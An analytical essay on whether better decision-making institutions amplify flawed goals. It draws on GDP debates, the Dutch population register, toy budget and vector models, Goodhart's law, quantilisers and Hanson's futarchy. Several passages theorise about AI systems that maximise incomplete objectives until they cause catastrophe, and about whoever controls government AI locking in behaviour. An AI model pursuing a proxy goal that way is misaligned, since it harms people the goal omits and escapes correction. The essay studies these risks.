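# Do better decision institutions amplify the goals they are given?

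## What the concern is and how a goal can be flawed

Governments, firms and markets turn what people want and know into action. Reformers have long tried to make them better at this through improved forecasts and voting rules, better-trained officials and, more recently, AI tools. Much of this work takes an institution's goals as given. A more competent institution does more good if its goals are good, but the concern is that it may do more harm if they are bad or leave out some of the people its decisions affect.

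Suppose the legislature of an upstream country wants to raise the incomes and improve the health of its own citizens. For decades it has done this badly. It put dams in the wrong places, its irrigation canals leaked, and most of the river's water flowed on to farmers in the country downstream. The legislature then acquires a perfect policy adviser, who can always name the best policy for any goal, and gives the adviser the same goal it has always had. The new dams are well placed, the canals hold water, and incomes at home rise, but very little water now crosses the border. The adviser had forecast the downstream losses to the hectare, and the members understood the forecast when they voted for the plan. They approved it because their goal gave those losses no weight.

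No such adviser exists, but parts of one are easy to imagine. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025), an essay on AI in the US federal government, describes legislative tools that would pool information from many stakeholders to find possible compromises, flag conflicting regulations, and check draft laws against existing statutes. The upstream legislature could use all of them.

A *decision institution* is any organised procedure that turns people's preferences and information into action, such as a government, a firm or a betting market whose prices determine policy. Its *stated goal* is the objective it pursues, whether or not that is the right one. *Decision quality* is how well its choices serve the stated goal, and *goal alignment* is how far the stated goal agrees with what is good for everyone affected. The adviser raised the legislature's decision quality as high as possible but did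 not change its goal alignment.

Of the two, goal alignment is much harder to judge. An auditor can compare an institution's results with its own targets, but to judge the targets someone must decide who counts and how much, and people disagree about that. Many would let a legislature favour its own citizens to some degree. The concern still applies under most of these views, because it requires only that the farmers downstream matter to some extent and are given no weight in the goal.

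*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for large groups of AI agents doing research. Collective capability is what the agents can accomplish together, and collective alignment is whether their work stays directed toward objectives and constraints that humans define. Collective alignment requires less than goal alignment as defined here, because agents that drained the river on the legislature's lawful instructions would still count as collectively aligned.

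### Three kinds of flaw

A stated goal is an *incomplete measure* when it leaves out or misweights something that the people who set it care about. The standard example is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces for the market. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress in 1934 that very little about a nation's welfare can be inferred from such a figure. Governments still watch GDP more closely than any other number, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. In remarks that the Daily Tribune published as *Bring the GDP Dashboard's indicators to life* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that deforestation, overfishing and the burning of fossil fuels all add to GDP, and that the total is the same whether income goes to billionaires or to the poor. Steering by such a number can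 also make it less reliable, because of what is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. This is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

A goal expresses *flawed values* when it accurately states what the people who set it want, but what they want is itself mistaken or ignores some of those affected. The upstream legislature has this flaw. A real example is the Indian Removal Act of 1830, which led the United States to expel Native American nations from their lands east of the Mississippi. The Act's supporters saw nothing missing from its goal. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson 2001), a study of how governments have used population data against the people it describes, points to three censuses that War Department agents took in connection with the expulsions: of the Choctaw in 1830, the Creek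 in 1833 and the Eastern Cherokee in 1835. More accurate counts would have made it easier to carry out the expulsions.

Population data also provides an example of a *later change of goals*, in which people build an institution for good ends and somebody later directs it to bad ones. In the 1930s the Netherlands set up a register to follow every resident "from cradle to grave". H. W. Methorst, the director-general of the Dutch statistics bureau, reported in 1938 that it would simplify municipal administration and make new social research possible. Seltzer and Anderson write that by early 1941, during the German occupation, Methorst's successor at the registration office, J. L. Lentz, had adapted the system to produce special registers of Jews and of Gypsies. These registers and the accompanying identity cards helped the authorities find people to deport to the death camps.

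Of the Jews living in the Netherlands, 73 percent died, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. The three countries differed in much besides their record-keeping, so these figures alone don't show that record-keeping made the difference. Better evidence comes from within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews under the same occupation. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that the refugees, unlike most Dutch Jews, avoided registration. People who had already fled the Nazis once may also have been quicker to hide, which would account for some of the gap. Even so, the register's completeness very likely made it useful to the occupiers as well as to town halls.

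### Why a better measure cures only one of them

People often group these flaws under a phrase like "bad metrics", which makes a better metric the natural remedy. That remedy is sound when the flaw is an incomplete measure. In May 2026, for example, a UN expert group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators to be used alongside GDP. The Tribune's *UN panel urges countries to move beyond GDP* reports that it would cover areas including health, work, wealth concentration and natural capital. If a government already cares about those things but has guided policy by a number that omits them, the dashboard brings its stated goal closer to its values.

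A better measure can only close the gap between the goal people wrote down and what they care about. If their values are the problem, there may be no gap to close. Correcting a measure can even do harm. Suppose the upstream legislature had been using the total harvest of the whole river basin as a rough stand-in for its citizens' prosperity. That measure would have included the downstream farms by accident. A statistician who replaced it with household income inside the border would have given the members a more faithful measure of what they wanted, but would also have removed the farmers' only protection.

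Repair is no more effective against a later change of goals. The Dutch register did not go wrong through any mistake in what Methorst measured in 1938, and whoever takes over an institution can replace its measures along with its goals. Useful precautions in this case include not collecting certain data, or making the data easy to destroy.

The distinction matters for AI as well. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer whose true preferences over outcomes are too complex to write down, and an agent that maximises an approximation of them. They show conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, as judged by the designer's own preferences. The flaw they model is an incomplete measure. If the approximation were perfect, the agent would do exactly what the designer wants, but this would not protect the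 farmers if the designer were the upstream legislature.

An outsider can't always tell from a goal alone whether it is an incomplete measure or reflects flawed values. Two governments may both steer by GDP, one because it has failed to measure the inequality it cares about, and the other because it has considered inequality and does not care. If inequality matters, the first has an incomplete measure and the second has flawed values. A rough test is to show the people who set the goal what it leaves out and see whether they want to change it. The UN panel's plan depends heavily on how governments would respond, since it asks them to set up dashboards that each country owns. In a legislature the test will often give a mixed result, because some members will be shocked by the forecast for the river and others will have expected it.

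### Earlier statements of the idea

The idea that a skill's worth depends on the end it serves is very old. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes a clever rogue who sees clearly how to reach his ends and is "mischievous in proportion to his cleverness". Socrates suggests that if someone had turned such a man around in his youth, the same faculty would have seen the truth just as keenly. His remedy is therefore to redirect the faculty rather than weaken it.

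In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to do what leads to a chosen goal and to achieve it. Cleverness deserves praise when the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" when the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the right goal. Because virtue sets the goal and practical wisdom finds the means, he concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good. A few chapters earlier, he says that a clever but bad man who gets what he set out to get by calculation has in one sense deliberated correctly, though what he has got is a great evil. Aristotle therefore distinguishes deliberating well toward a particular goal, which is what decision quality means here, from deliberating well without qualification.

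Aristotle's clever man brings an evil on himself, whereas the legislature's upstream members benefit from their plan and others bear the loss. Aristotle also writes that good natural dispositions are hurtful without reason, and compares them to a strong body that stumbles badly because it moves without sight. Similarly, an institution with good goals can still do a lot of damage if it chooses badly.

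Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) opens with the claim that nothing is good without limitation except a good will. Understanding, wit, judgement, power and wealth can all become extremely harmful if the will that uses them is not good. Kant then extends the point to moderation, self-control and sober reflection, which the ancients had praised without reserve. His example is "the cold-bloodedness of a villain", which makes the villain both far more dangerous and more abominable. This matters for institutions because many reforms of decision-making try to produce calm and orderly deliberation. Kant also claims that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing. This may be right as a judgement of persons, but it applies less well to institutions, since a legislature that wished its neighbours well and achieved nothing for them would be of little use to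 them.

### The concern in 2021, and three answers to it

The idea came up in a 2021 discussion of *futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that voters should define a measure of national welfare and betting markets should choose the policies expected to raise it. One possible objection was that futarchy might help a society pursue more efficiently whatever measures most people sincerely think good, while those measures ignore many or almost all of the beings whose welfare matters, including those not yet born. Futarchy might quadruple the welfare of one population and do nothing for others that matter more, or harm them. This objection was presented as different from Goodhart's law, since the measures could perfectly match the values of the people pursuing them. In the terms used here, the objection concerns flawed values, and it would stand even if voters solved every measurement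 problem.

Even if existing democracies ignore the same beings, futarchy could be worse for them because it may be better at reaching the same goals. A democracy that overlooks the farmers downstream but builds leaky canals leaves them some water, and watertight canals would leave them less. The leaks may still not be worth keeping, because the same incompetence also spoils the good that the legislature tries to do.

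People disagree about how competence and goals affect each other, and they give three main answers. One is that competence amplifies whatever goals it serves. Plato and Kant make this point about individuals, using the examples of a rogue and a villain. For governments, an obvious test is the record of the German state under successive rulers. If this view is right, a perfect adviser to an upstream government that ignores the people downstream would help it leave them with a dry river.

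Others expect competence to improve the goals themselves. According to Aristotle, Socrates thought the virtues were forms of knowledge. If so, members who fully understood what they were doing to the farmers would begin to care about them. Aristotle thought Socrates was half right, because virtue does involve practical wisdom, but wickedness makes people mistaken about the starting-points of action. An adviser who reasons only from the members' own starting-point would struggle to correct that mistake.

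The remaining answer is that the effect depends on safeguards, such as a treaty over the river, a court that can enforce it, or officials who can refuse an order. Vaintrob makes a similar argument about AI in the US government. A government that is slow to adopt AI may be unable to cope with the dangers AI brings, so competence is worth having. Yet whoever controls the government's AI systems might lock in behaviour that later officials would find very hard to change. Vaintrob therefore recommends a few strong safeguards that are easy to apply, because agencies drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when safeguards are most needed.

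## How competence and a flawed goal combine: two simple models

According to a 2021 rule of thumb, an institution's benefit is roughly its goal alignment times its decision quality, times other factors such as its power. Because alignment and decision quality are multiplied, the goal determines whether better decisions help, do harm or change little. If they were added instead, better decisions would help a little whatever the goal. The rule is only a sketch, with no units or conditions, but a little geometry makes it exact.

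### A goal that points the wrong way

Suppose the upstream legislature spends on two programmes, irrigation and flood defences. Any plan can be drawn as an arrow on graph paper, with irrigation measured to the right and flood defences measured upward. The legislature's goal is also an arrow, g, whose direction shows the relative weight it gives each programme. If g is (3, 1), the legislature values a unit of irrigation three times as much as a unit of flood defence. Another arrow, w, shows what a unit of each programme is really worth to everyone affected, including the farmers downstream.

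Let r be the legislature's capacity, meaning the length of the longest arrow it can carry out. Among all plans of length r, the one that scores highest on the goal points exactly along g. A legislature that chooses well therefore moves a distance r in that direction, and true value changes by

r × |w| × cos θ

Here |w|, the length of w, measures how much is at stake, and θ is the angle between g and w. The cosine of θ is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If cos θ stands for goal alignment and r for decision quality, the formula is the rule of thumb, with |w| as one of the other factors.

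If g = (3, 1) and w = (1, 2), flood defences do twice as much good as irrigation, but the goal gives irrigation three times the weight of flood defences. The angle between g and w is only 45 degrees, so each unit of capacity still adds about 1.58 to true value. With r = 10, the legislature adds 15.8. It would have added 22.4 by following w, so its mistaken weights reduce the gain by about 29 percent.

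Suppose instead that each canal takes more from the farmers downstream than it gives to those upstream, so that w = (−1, 2). The goal is still (3, 1), but the angle is now about 98 degrees, and each unit of capacity lowers true value by about 0.32. Raising r from 1 to 10 therefore moves true value from −0.32 to −3.2. At r = 10 the plan consists of about 9.5 units of irrigation, which lower true value by 9.5, and 3.2 units of flood defence, which raise it by 6.3. The legislature's plans and its score on its own goal are the same as in the more favourable case, so an auditor who looked only at those could not tell the two cases apart.

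Capacity also raises the value of getting the goal right. If the legislature with w = (−1, 2) weighted its two programmes equally, each unit of capacity would add 0.71 instead of subtracting 0.32. That change of goal is worth about 1 at r = 1 and about 10 at r = 10. The formula also covers institutions whose efforts backfire. An advocacy group that turns the public against whatever it supports has a negative r, so giving it a better cause makes the outcome worse.

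The geometry owes most to the economist George Baker, who studied how employers should pay people when they can measure only a stand-in for what they want. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay based on such a measure does not in general give workers ideal incentives, even if they don't mind risk. How well the contract works depends on how the measure relates to the employer's objective. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. The model here represents distortion by the angle θ and leaves out risk, the extent to which a result depends on luck. The setting also differs, because an employer who knows that a measure is distorted can attach less pay to it, whereas a legislature that believes in its goal has no such reason to pursue it less strongly.

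The model's main weakness is that it assumes effects are linear. The hundredth canal has the same effect as the first, so a goal that does good at low capacity does good at any capacity. In many worrying cases, the institution does good at first but then pursues its goal to the point of doing harm.

### A goal that leaves something out

In one model, a health ministry divides a budget of 100 between treating patients, x, and preventing disease, y. The people who run it care about both, and true value is √x + √y. The square roots mean that each extra unit of spending does less good than the one before. But prevention is hard to count, so the ministry's stated goal is √x alone. Initially, it spends 10 on treatment and 90 on prevention out of habit. As it gets better at pursuing its stated goal, it moves money from prevention to treatment.

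| Treatment (x) | Prevention (y) | Stated goal (√x) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The stated goal rises in every row of the table. True value rises until the split is even and then falls, and once treatment takes more than 90 the public is worse off than before the ministry improved. The damage is concentrated at the end, where moving the last unit lowers true value by almost a full point. An evaluator who visited at the halfway mark would find that both the stated goal and true value had risen, and might well recommend moving more units to treatment.

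A competent institution may also gain a larger budget. If the budget grows to B and all of it goes to treatment, true value is √B. This exceeds the original 12.6 when B is above 160, and it exceeds 14.1, the best possible result with the original budget, when B is above 200. Growth can therefore outweigh misallocation, and defenders of steering by GDP could make this argument. The required growth depends on how much the goal omits. With ten equally valuable services and a goal that counts only one, the budget would have to grow tenfold to match the best use of the original budget.

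The argument also assumes that treatment can make up for missing prevention. Suppose instead that true value were √x × √y, so that neither is any use without the other. The splits (10, 90), (50, 50) and (100, 0) would then give 30, 50 and 0, and no budget would be large enough to compensate for spending nothing on prevention. Whether a richer but lopsided institution leaves people better off therefore depends on whether the things it funds can make up for the things it neglects.

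### When the omission becomes ruinous

In the ministry's case the harm has a limit, because prevention spending can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when harm has no such limit. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. Resources are scarce, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. A designer gives a machine a goal that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps raising its score as far as it can.

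They first prove that if the machine settles in a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly without affecting its score and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count. This would increase its score, so the machine could not have settled in a final state.

This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The main theorem concerns the cases where it is not. For any level of true value, however low, the machine will eventually push true value to that level or below if an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds for every method the machine might use and every incomplete goal the designer might have chosen, provided that the score rises with each attribute it counts.

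The theorem holds exactly when a compactness condition is met: for any chosen level of true value, the set of states that are at least that good and achievable with the available resources must be closed and bounded. Loosely, if the machine changes the world far enough in any direction, it either runs out of resources or makes things worse than the chosen level, so gains in the counted attributes can't offset losses in the omitted ones forever. The condition is met, for example, if benefits and resource use each add up across attributes, the resources needed per unit of an attribute never shrink toward zero, and the benefit per unit of resources falls toward zero as an attribute grows.

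Suppose instead that the ministry can push prevention below zero by selling off sewage works, and that each unit below zero reduces true value by 0.1. If it sells 300 units and spends the proceeds on treatment, its score doubles from 10 to 20, but true value falls from 10 to −10. If it sells 1,500 units, its score reaches 40 and true value falls to −110. Because its score rises with each sale, the ministry has a reason to continue as long as there is something left to sell.

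Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the goal because the others are harder to measure. As the system optimizes this goal, true value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens with any other pair of attributes, so choosing a better pair would not have prevented the drop in this example.

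It is unclear how far this applies to real institutions. In its 2020 summary of the paper's reviews, NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, included a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. Neth raises two more specific objections in *Against Proxy Optimization*. First, the theorem predicts harm only if the floors are low, and they may not be. Second, compactness rules out any measure of true value that has a worst possible level, although people can plainly over-pursue a narrow goal even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The original ministry, for example, still overshoots even though its true value can never fall below zero.

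Neth proposes a condition that fits such cases better. Some attribute missing from the goal must be above its floor today, and every affordable state with that attribute at its floor must be worse than the present. If so, an institution that pursues its goal to the end will leave people worse off than they are now. The ministry meets the condition with a budget of 100, because its present split is worth 12.6 and the best it can do without prevention is 10. It no longer meets the condition once the budget exceeds 160, because growth can then make up for the lost prevention.

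The kind of incompetence an institution starts with also matters a great deal. Suppose the ministry had been wasting 60 of its 100 and spending only 10 on treatment and 30 on prevention. True value would then be 8.6, and even spending everything on treatment would be an improvement. A ministry that simply wastes money therefore has less to lose from the single-minded pursuit of a narrow goal than one whose inefficiency happens to keep its spending balanced.

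All these results describe where the process ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. An institution might reach the harmful range in a year or in a century.

### Keeping the pressure low, or changing the measure

Economists reached a related conclusion about pay thirty years earlier. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when only some of a job's tasks are measurable, rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the rest. The best contract may therefore reward the measurable tasks less strongly than it could. In Holmström and Milgrom's example, a school that pays teachers by test scores, which are easy to measure, will get more test preparation and less work on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. A 1994 paper by Baker and colleagues gives the example of a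 garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the lesson to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a quick journey, but find it hard to reward letting other drivers merge. If they reward speed as strongly as they can, this courtesy may disappear. So the designer deliberately rewards speed less, accepting slower journeys to protect a courtesy that the stated goal omits.

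Another approach is to keep changing the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine can keep improving outcomes even if its goal never includes more than a few attributes, as long as people keep choosing the ones where a little more would currently do the most good for the resources it uses. At the ministry's starting point, an extra unit of treatment does three times as much good as an extra unit of prevention, so the goal should count treatment. At the even split, an extra unit of either does equal good, and past that point the goal should count prevention instead. This works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

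Neth objects that the method requires people to know how much good each attribute is doing, including those left out because nobody could measure them. He suggests a less demanding rule: pursue the best available measure until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires people to know only whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to tell, because the effects of cutting prevention may take twenty years to appear, and a recession or an epidemic during that time could make them difficult to trace.

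A fixed minimum is cruder but needs less information. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, note that people who set up an optimisation often put ethical or social standards into its constraints, the limits that any solution must stay within. Suppose a law requires the ministry to spend at least 30 on prevention. However single-minded it is, it will end at (70, 30). True value there is 13.8, close to the best possible 14.1, even though 30 is not the ideal amount.

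### Why a nearly correct goal can be safe

Another simple model supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose a government must choose from a fixed list of policies, and scores each one by its stated goal. If every score is within some small amount ε of the policy's true value, the policy with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the best policy's score can be at most ε too low and the chosen policy's score at most ε too high. If scores run from 0 to 100 and none is off by more than 3, the government loses at most 6 points.

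Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, proves a bound of this kind for someone who lets an AI system make their purchases when the system's objective differs slightly from their welfare. The proof requires a common scale for the two objectives, a limit on how far they can differ, and technical conditions that ensure a best choice exists.

Competence improves the guarantee. An institution that falls short of the highest available score by δ can lose up to δ + 2ε. As the institution becomes more competent, δ shrinks to zero and 2ε stays the same. So on a fixed list with a nearly correct goal, there is no reason to prefer a less competent government.

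The bound holds for the ministry but is too loose to be of much use. The ministry's goal omits √y, which can be anything from 0 to 10. Even if the ministry adds a constant 5 to its scores to centre the errors, ε is still 5, so the bound guarantees only that it will lose no more than 10 out of a possible 14.1, while its actual loss is 4.1.

The more important limitation is that the list of options is fixed. Competent institutions choose better among familiar options, but they also think of new ones, and the bound applies to a new option only if the goal is accurate for that option too. In the vector model, the possible gap ε between the goal and true value grows in proportion to r, because a legislature with more capacity can go further from where it started. Going from r = 1 to r = 10 therefore multiplies ε by ten.

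New options also make the usual way of checking a goal less reliable. People tend to test a measure on ordinary cases and find that it is right on average, but the bound depends on the worst error anywhere on the list. Suppose a goal scores a thousand familiar policies to within one point of their true value, and an adviser then designs a disastrous policy that scores 50 points higher than any of them. The average error hardly changes. A weak institution would probably never have found the new policy, but a strong one will choose it at once because of its score.

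In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways Goodhart's law can produce this kind of failure. A stronger search is dangerous in only some of them. The mildest, which they call regressional, arises when scores contain random errors, because the top scorer then probably owes its place partly to an error in its favour. If true value and error are independent and follow bell curves with equal spread, a policy that scores 4 points above the mean will, on average, have a true value only 2 points above it. People will be disappointed, but choosing a higher scorer still helps.

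In the extremal form, a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails far outside it. The ministry's score was a good guide to true value while treatment was underfunded, but became misleading afterwards. In the causal form, two things are correlated because something else causes both. Children from homes with many books do better at school, but partly because of their parents' education, so a government that posted books to every home would greatly increase the number of books but improve the children's results much less. In the adversarial form, other people, such as the garage's mechanics, learn what the measure rewards and manipulate it. In all three forms, trying harder to raise the measure can bring no benefit or do harm, even if people checked the measure beforehand and found nothing wrong.

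### Choosing well, but not too well

If the danger lies in strange options with very high scores, an institution could choose not to search for the highest score. Jessica Taylor developed a version of this idea for AI in a 2016 paper on what she called quantilisers. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the method. A quantiliser starts with a set of ordinary actions, weighted for instance by how likely a human would be to take them. It ranks these by how well they serve the stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction, q.

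Suppose the upstream legislature's officials would ordinarily produce one of a thousand different bills, all equally likely. With q = 0.1, the adviser ranks the bills and draws one at random from the best hundred. Each of those now has a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen instead of 1 in 1,000. Since no bill is more than ten times as likely as before, the expected harm is at most ten times what the officials would have caused, whatever hidden harm the bills may contain. In general, it is at most 1/q times as large. If one of the thousand bills is catastrophic, a quantiliser that draws from the top tenth enacts it at most 1 percent of the time, whereas an adviser who always took the top bill would always enact it if it ranked first.

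The guarantee holds even if no one knows what the hidden harm is. Taylor also proved that no method with the same protection does better on the stated goal.

The main drawback of this protection is that the legislature will usually miss the best ideas. If one bill among the thousand would transform the country for the better, the legislature will enact it at most 1 percent of the time, and it will never enact a brilliant plan that no official would have drafted. A smaller q recovers some of the lost performance but weakens the guarantee. With q = 0.01, the expected harm can be a hundred times the ordinary level.

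The result also depends heavily on which actions count as ordinary. Suppose the health ministry draws from its own past budgets, and these put treatment anywhere between 5 and 55. The top tenth lie between 50 and 55, and their true value is about 14.1, almost the best possible. If past budgets had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, the top tenth would lie between 90 and 100 and be worth 11.9 on average. That is better than the 10 a maximising ministry would get, but worse than the 13.3 it would average by picking any past budget at random.

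Repeated choices are a further difficulty, because the guarantee applies to each choice separately. If an institution picks from the top eighth twice, a harmful pair of actions can become 64 times as likely as usual. The limit of eight still applies where harms simply add up over time, but it can fail where decisions are harmless singly and dangerous in combination, such as a series of small dams that together dry out a river. MIRI notes that quantilisers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences, because ordinary behaviour is then already risky and the method may multiply that risk. A writer at Forethought, a research organisation, said in a reply to a reader that how to train an AI system to be a quantiliser is an open problem.

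### Which model fits which flaw

The budget model fits an incomplete measure, because true value rises at first and falls only when neglect of what the measure leaves out goes too far. The vector model with an angle above 90 degrees fits the worst flawed values, where pursuing the goal does harm from the start. The Indian Removal Act is an example, since its purpose was to expel people and even moderate success would have harmed them.

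Many flawed values are closer to indifference than hostility, and the budget model often suits these better. Let x be the water the upstream country keeps and y the water that flows on to its neighbour. Taking a little from a full river may do more good upstream than harm downstream, while taking the last of it does far more harm than good. The curve can be identical to the ministry's. But if both groups saw the table, the ministry's officials would want to move back toward an even split, while the legislature's members would judge by the column for their own goal, where the last row is best.

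Updating the measure or stopping when things get worse would therefore not help the farmers. A guaranteed minimum flow would protect them, but they would probably need a treaty to get it. Quantilisers would do little for them, because they limit expected harm only to 1/q times the expected harm from the legislature's ordinary bills, which is already large if those bills take most of the river.

In the vector model, a later change of goals replaces one arrow with another after the institution has built up its capacity. Suppose the founders' goal has a cosine of 0.9 with true value, and their possible successors' goal has a cosine of −0.9. If the stakes are the same under both, extra capacity is worth building as long as the chance of a takeover is below one half. If the founders' own goal is only loosely aligned, at 0.3, the limit falls to one quarter. The stakes may be far from equal, however,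 as they were with the Dutch population register. If well-aligned founders can do only a tenth as much good with the extra capacity as their successors can do harm, building it is a mistake when the chance of a takeover exceeds about 9 percent.

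## Futarchy: voting on goals and letting markets choose the policies

Most governments set goals and choose policies in the same debates, so when a law turns out badly, it is hard to tell whether the goal or the forecast was at fault. Futarchy separates these tasks by letting voters set the goal and using betting markets to choose the policies. Of the institutions anyone has worked out in detail, it comes closest to the upstream legislature's perfect adviser.

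In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) bases the case for futarchy on three assumptions: that democracies fail largely because they don't gather enough of the available information, that speculative markets are the best general institutions we know of for gathering it, and that people can tell after the fact which nations have been rich and happy and which poor and miserable. His evidence for markets includes US presidential elections, where betting markets came closer to the result than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons, and Hewlett Packard, where markets predicted printer sales better than the company's official forecasts six times out of eight.

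The most important assumption here is about why democracies fail. Hanson calls a policy bad if it in effect hurts most voters, and he blames missing information if voters would have rejected the policy had they known this. By this standard, the dams upstream are not a failure, because the voters gained from them and the legislature had read the forecast.

Hanson considers whether democracy's biggest problem lies elsewhere. He answers that voters would still choose the values, so people could adjust that part of the system to deal with other problems. One of his examples is a government that has to pay off groups powerful enough to overthrow it. Instead of giving them money, it could increase the weight its welfare measure gives to outcomes they favour. This might well keep the peace, but the measure would then reflect bargaining power as well as what voters think is good.

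### From a bet to a law

Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, W, from 0 to 1, and official agencies later calculate its value. When someone proposes a new policy, N, two markets open for an asset that will pay W dollars. The exchange cancels all trades in the first market unless N becomes law, and all trades in the second unless the status quo, Q, stays in place. Traders in the first market gain or lose nothing if N fails, so they only need to estimate what welfare would be if it passed. The price in that market is therefore an estimate of E[W|N], the expected value of W given N, and the price in the second is an estimate of E[W|Q].

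Suppose N is a reform of the country's ports, and the prices settle at 0.62 with the reform and 0.60 without it. A trader who expects W to be 0.65 with the reform buys 1,000 of the assets for $620. If the reform is not adopted, she gets her money back. If it is adopted and W is 0.65, she collects $650 and makes $30, but if W is 0.58, she loses $40. Anyone with good reason to think a price is wrong can therefore expect to profit by correcting it.

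The reform raises expected welfare by 0.02, and it becomes law at once if that gap is clear. Hanson suggests that a clear gap might be, for example, at least twice the spread between buyers' and sellers' offers in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. The reform would then pass if the spreads were 0.005, which require a gap of 0.01, but not if they were 0.015, which require a gap of 0.03.

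*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* and some other critiques object that conditional prices do not show what a decision causes. That objection is about the forecasts. Even if the forecasts were perfect, traders would have no reason to ask whether W is worth raising. Hanson regards this neutrality as a strength. He writes that the result could be anything from extreme socialism to a minimal state, depending on what legislators ask for and what speculators expect to work. Rich and selfish traders would approve policies that hurt the rich, because each of them has little influence over policy but a lot over their own winnings. By the same reasoning, traders with family downstream would approve the dams.

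### What the measure could count

Hanson's simplest version of W is an average of the square root of GDP over the indefinite future, with later years discounted by a few percent annually. A slightly more complex version sums the square roots of each subgroup's GDP, which favours poorer groups. If a group's GDP rises from 100 to 121, its square root rises from 10 to 11, but adding 21 to a GDP of 10,000 raises the square root by only about 0.1. Representatives could also give some groups more weight than others, which Hanson notes might lead to affirmative action or discrimination. Fuller versions would add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality, cultural prowess and happiness.

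The measure could also include foreigners and animals. As an example, Hanson suggests a weight of 10 percent for any person anywhere, and 50 percent for allies, possible children, and likely immigrants and emigrants. Suppose a dam is worth 100 to the upstream country and does 300 of damage to farmers downstream. If the farmers have a weight of 10 percent, the dam scores 100 − 30 = 70 and passes. At 50 percent, it scores 100 − 150 = −50 and fails. The dam fails only if the farmers' weight is more than one third. A weight of 10 percent would still stop a dam that did the same damage but was worth only 20 upstream, while a weight of zero would stop neither dam.

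Hanson imagines nations agreeing by treaty on how much weight each gives the others' welfare in its own measure. For the farmers, such a treaty would be broader than a guaranteed minimum flow, because it would apply to decisions about trade or pollution as well as water.

People in the distant future are harder to protect. At a discount rate of 3 percent, welfare a century from now counts about 5 percent as much as welfare today, and welfare two centuries from now about 0.3 percent. Market prices also leave out the risk of extinction, because nobody can collect on a bet if the policy has destroyed the world. Hanson suggests that agencies could estimate the chances of destruction that the nation has run so far and include them in W.

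### Protecting the measure

The more that depends on a number, the more people have to gain by tampering with it. To limit corruption, Hanson proposes having several agencies collect similar data and using the median of their estimates. If three agencies report 0.60, 0.61 and 0.75, the official figure is 0.61, so one corrupt agency can't move it far. He adds that most rich countries have kept corruption in long-term GDP figures to a tolerable level, even though much already depends on them.

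One of his warnings is about the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of its nails and so produced a few enormous ones. Extra agencies would not have helped, because the factory could have reported its tonnage honestly, and three inspectors weighing the nails separately would have agreed.

Another danger is a policy that raises the reported welfare figure without making anyone better off, such as a law that puts the statistics office under the ministry it assesses. Markets would approve such a law because traders bet on the reported figure. Hanson would therefore bar markets from approving any proposal that substantially changes how agencies measure welfare, and he is wary of letting them change the political process that defines it. If a treaty included new welfare weights, the democratic side of government would decide on the weights and markets would judge the rest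 of the treaty.

Representatives could also cheat by writing a policy into the definition of W. If they wanted a certain road, they could add a term that took a large value once the road existed, and traders would then have to agree that building it would raise W. Hanson suggests that courts could strike down such definitions, much as they stop tax laws from singling out one person too directly. If the courts failed, the country would return to something like ordinary democracy. Courts may find these definitions hard to identify, however, because Hanson also allows W to count actions that people consider good or bad in themselves. A court would have trouble deciding, for example, whether "hectares under irrigation" was something people valued in itself or a way to get a dam built.

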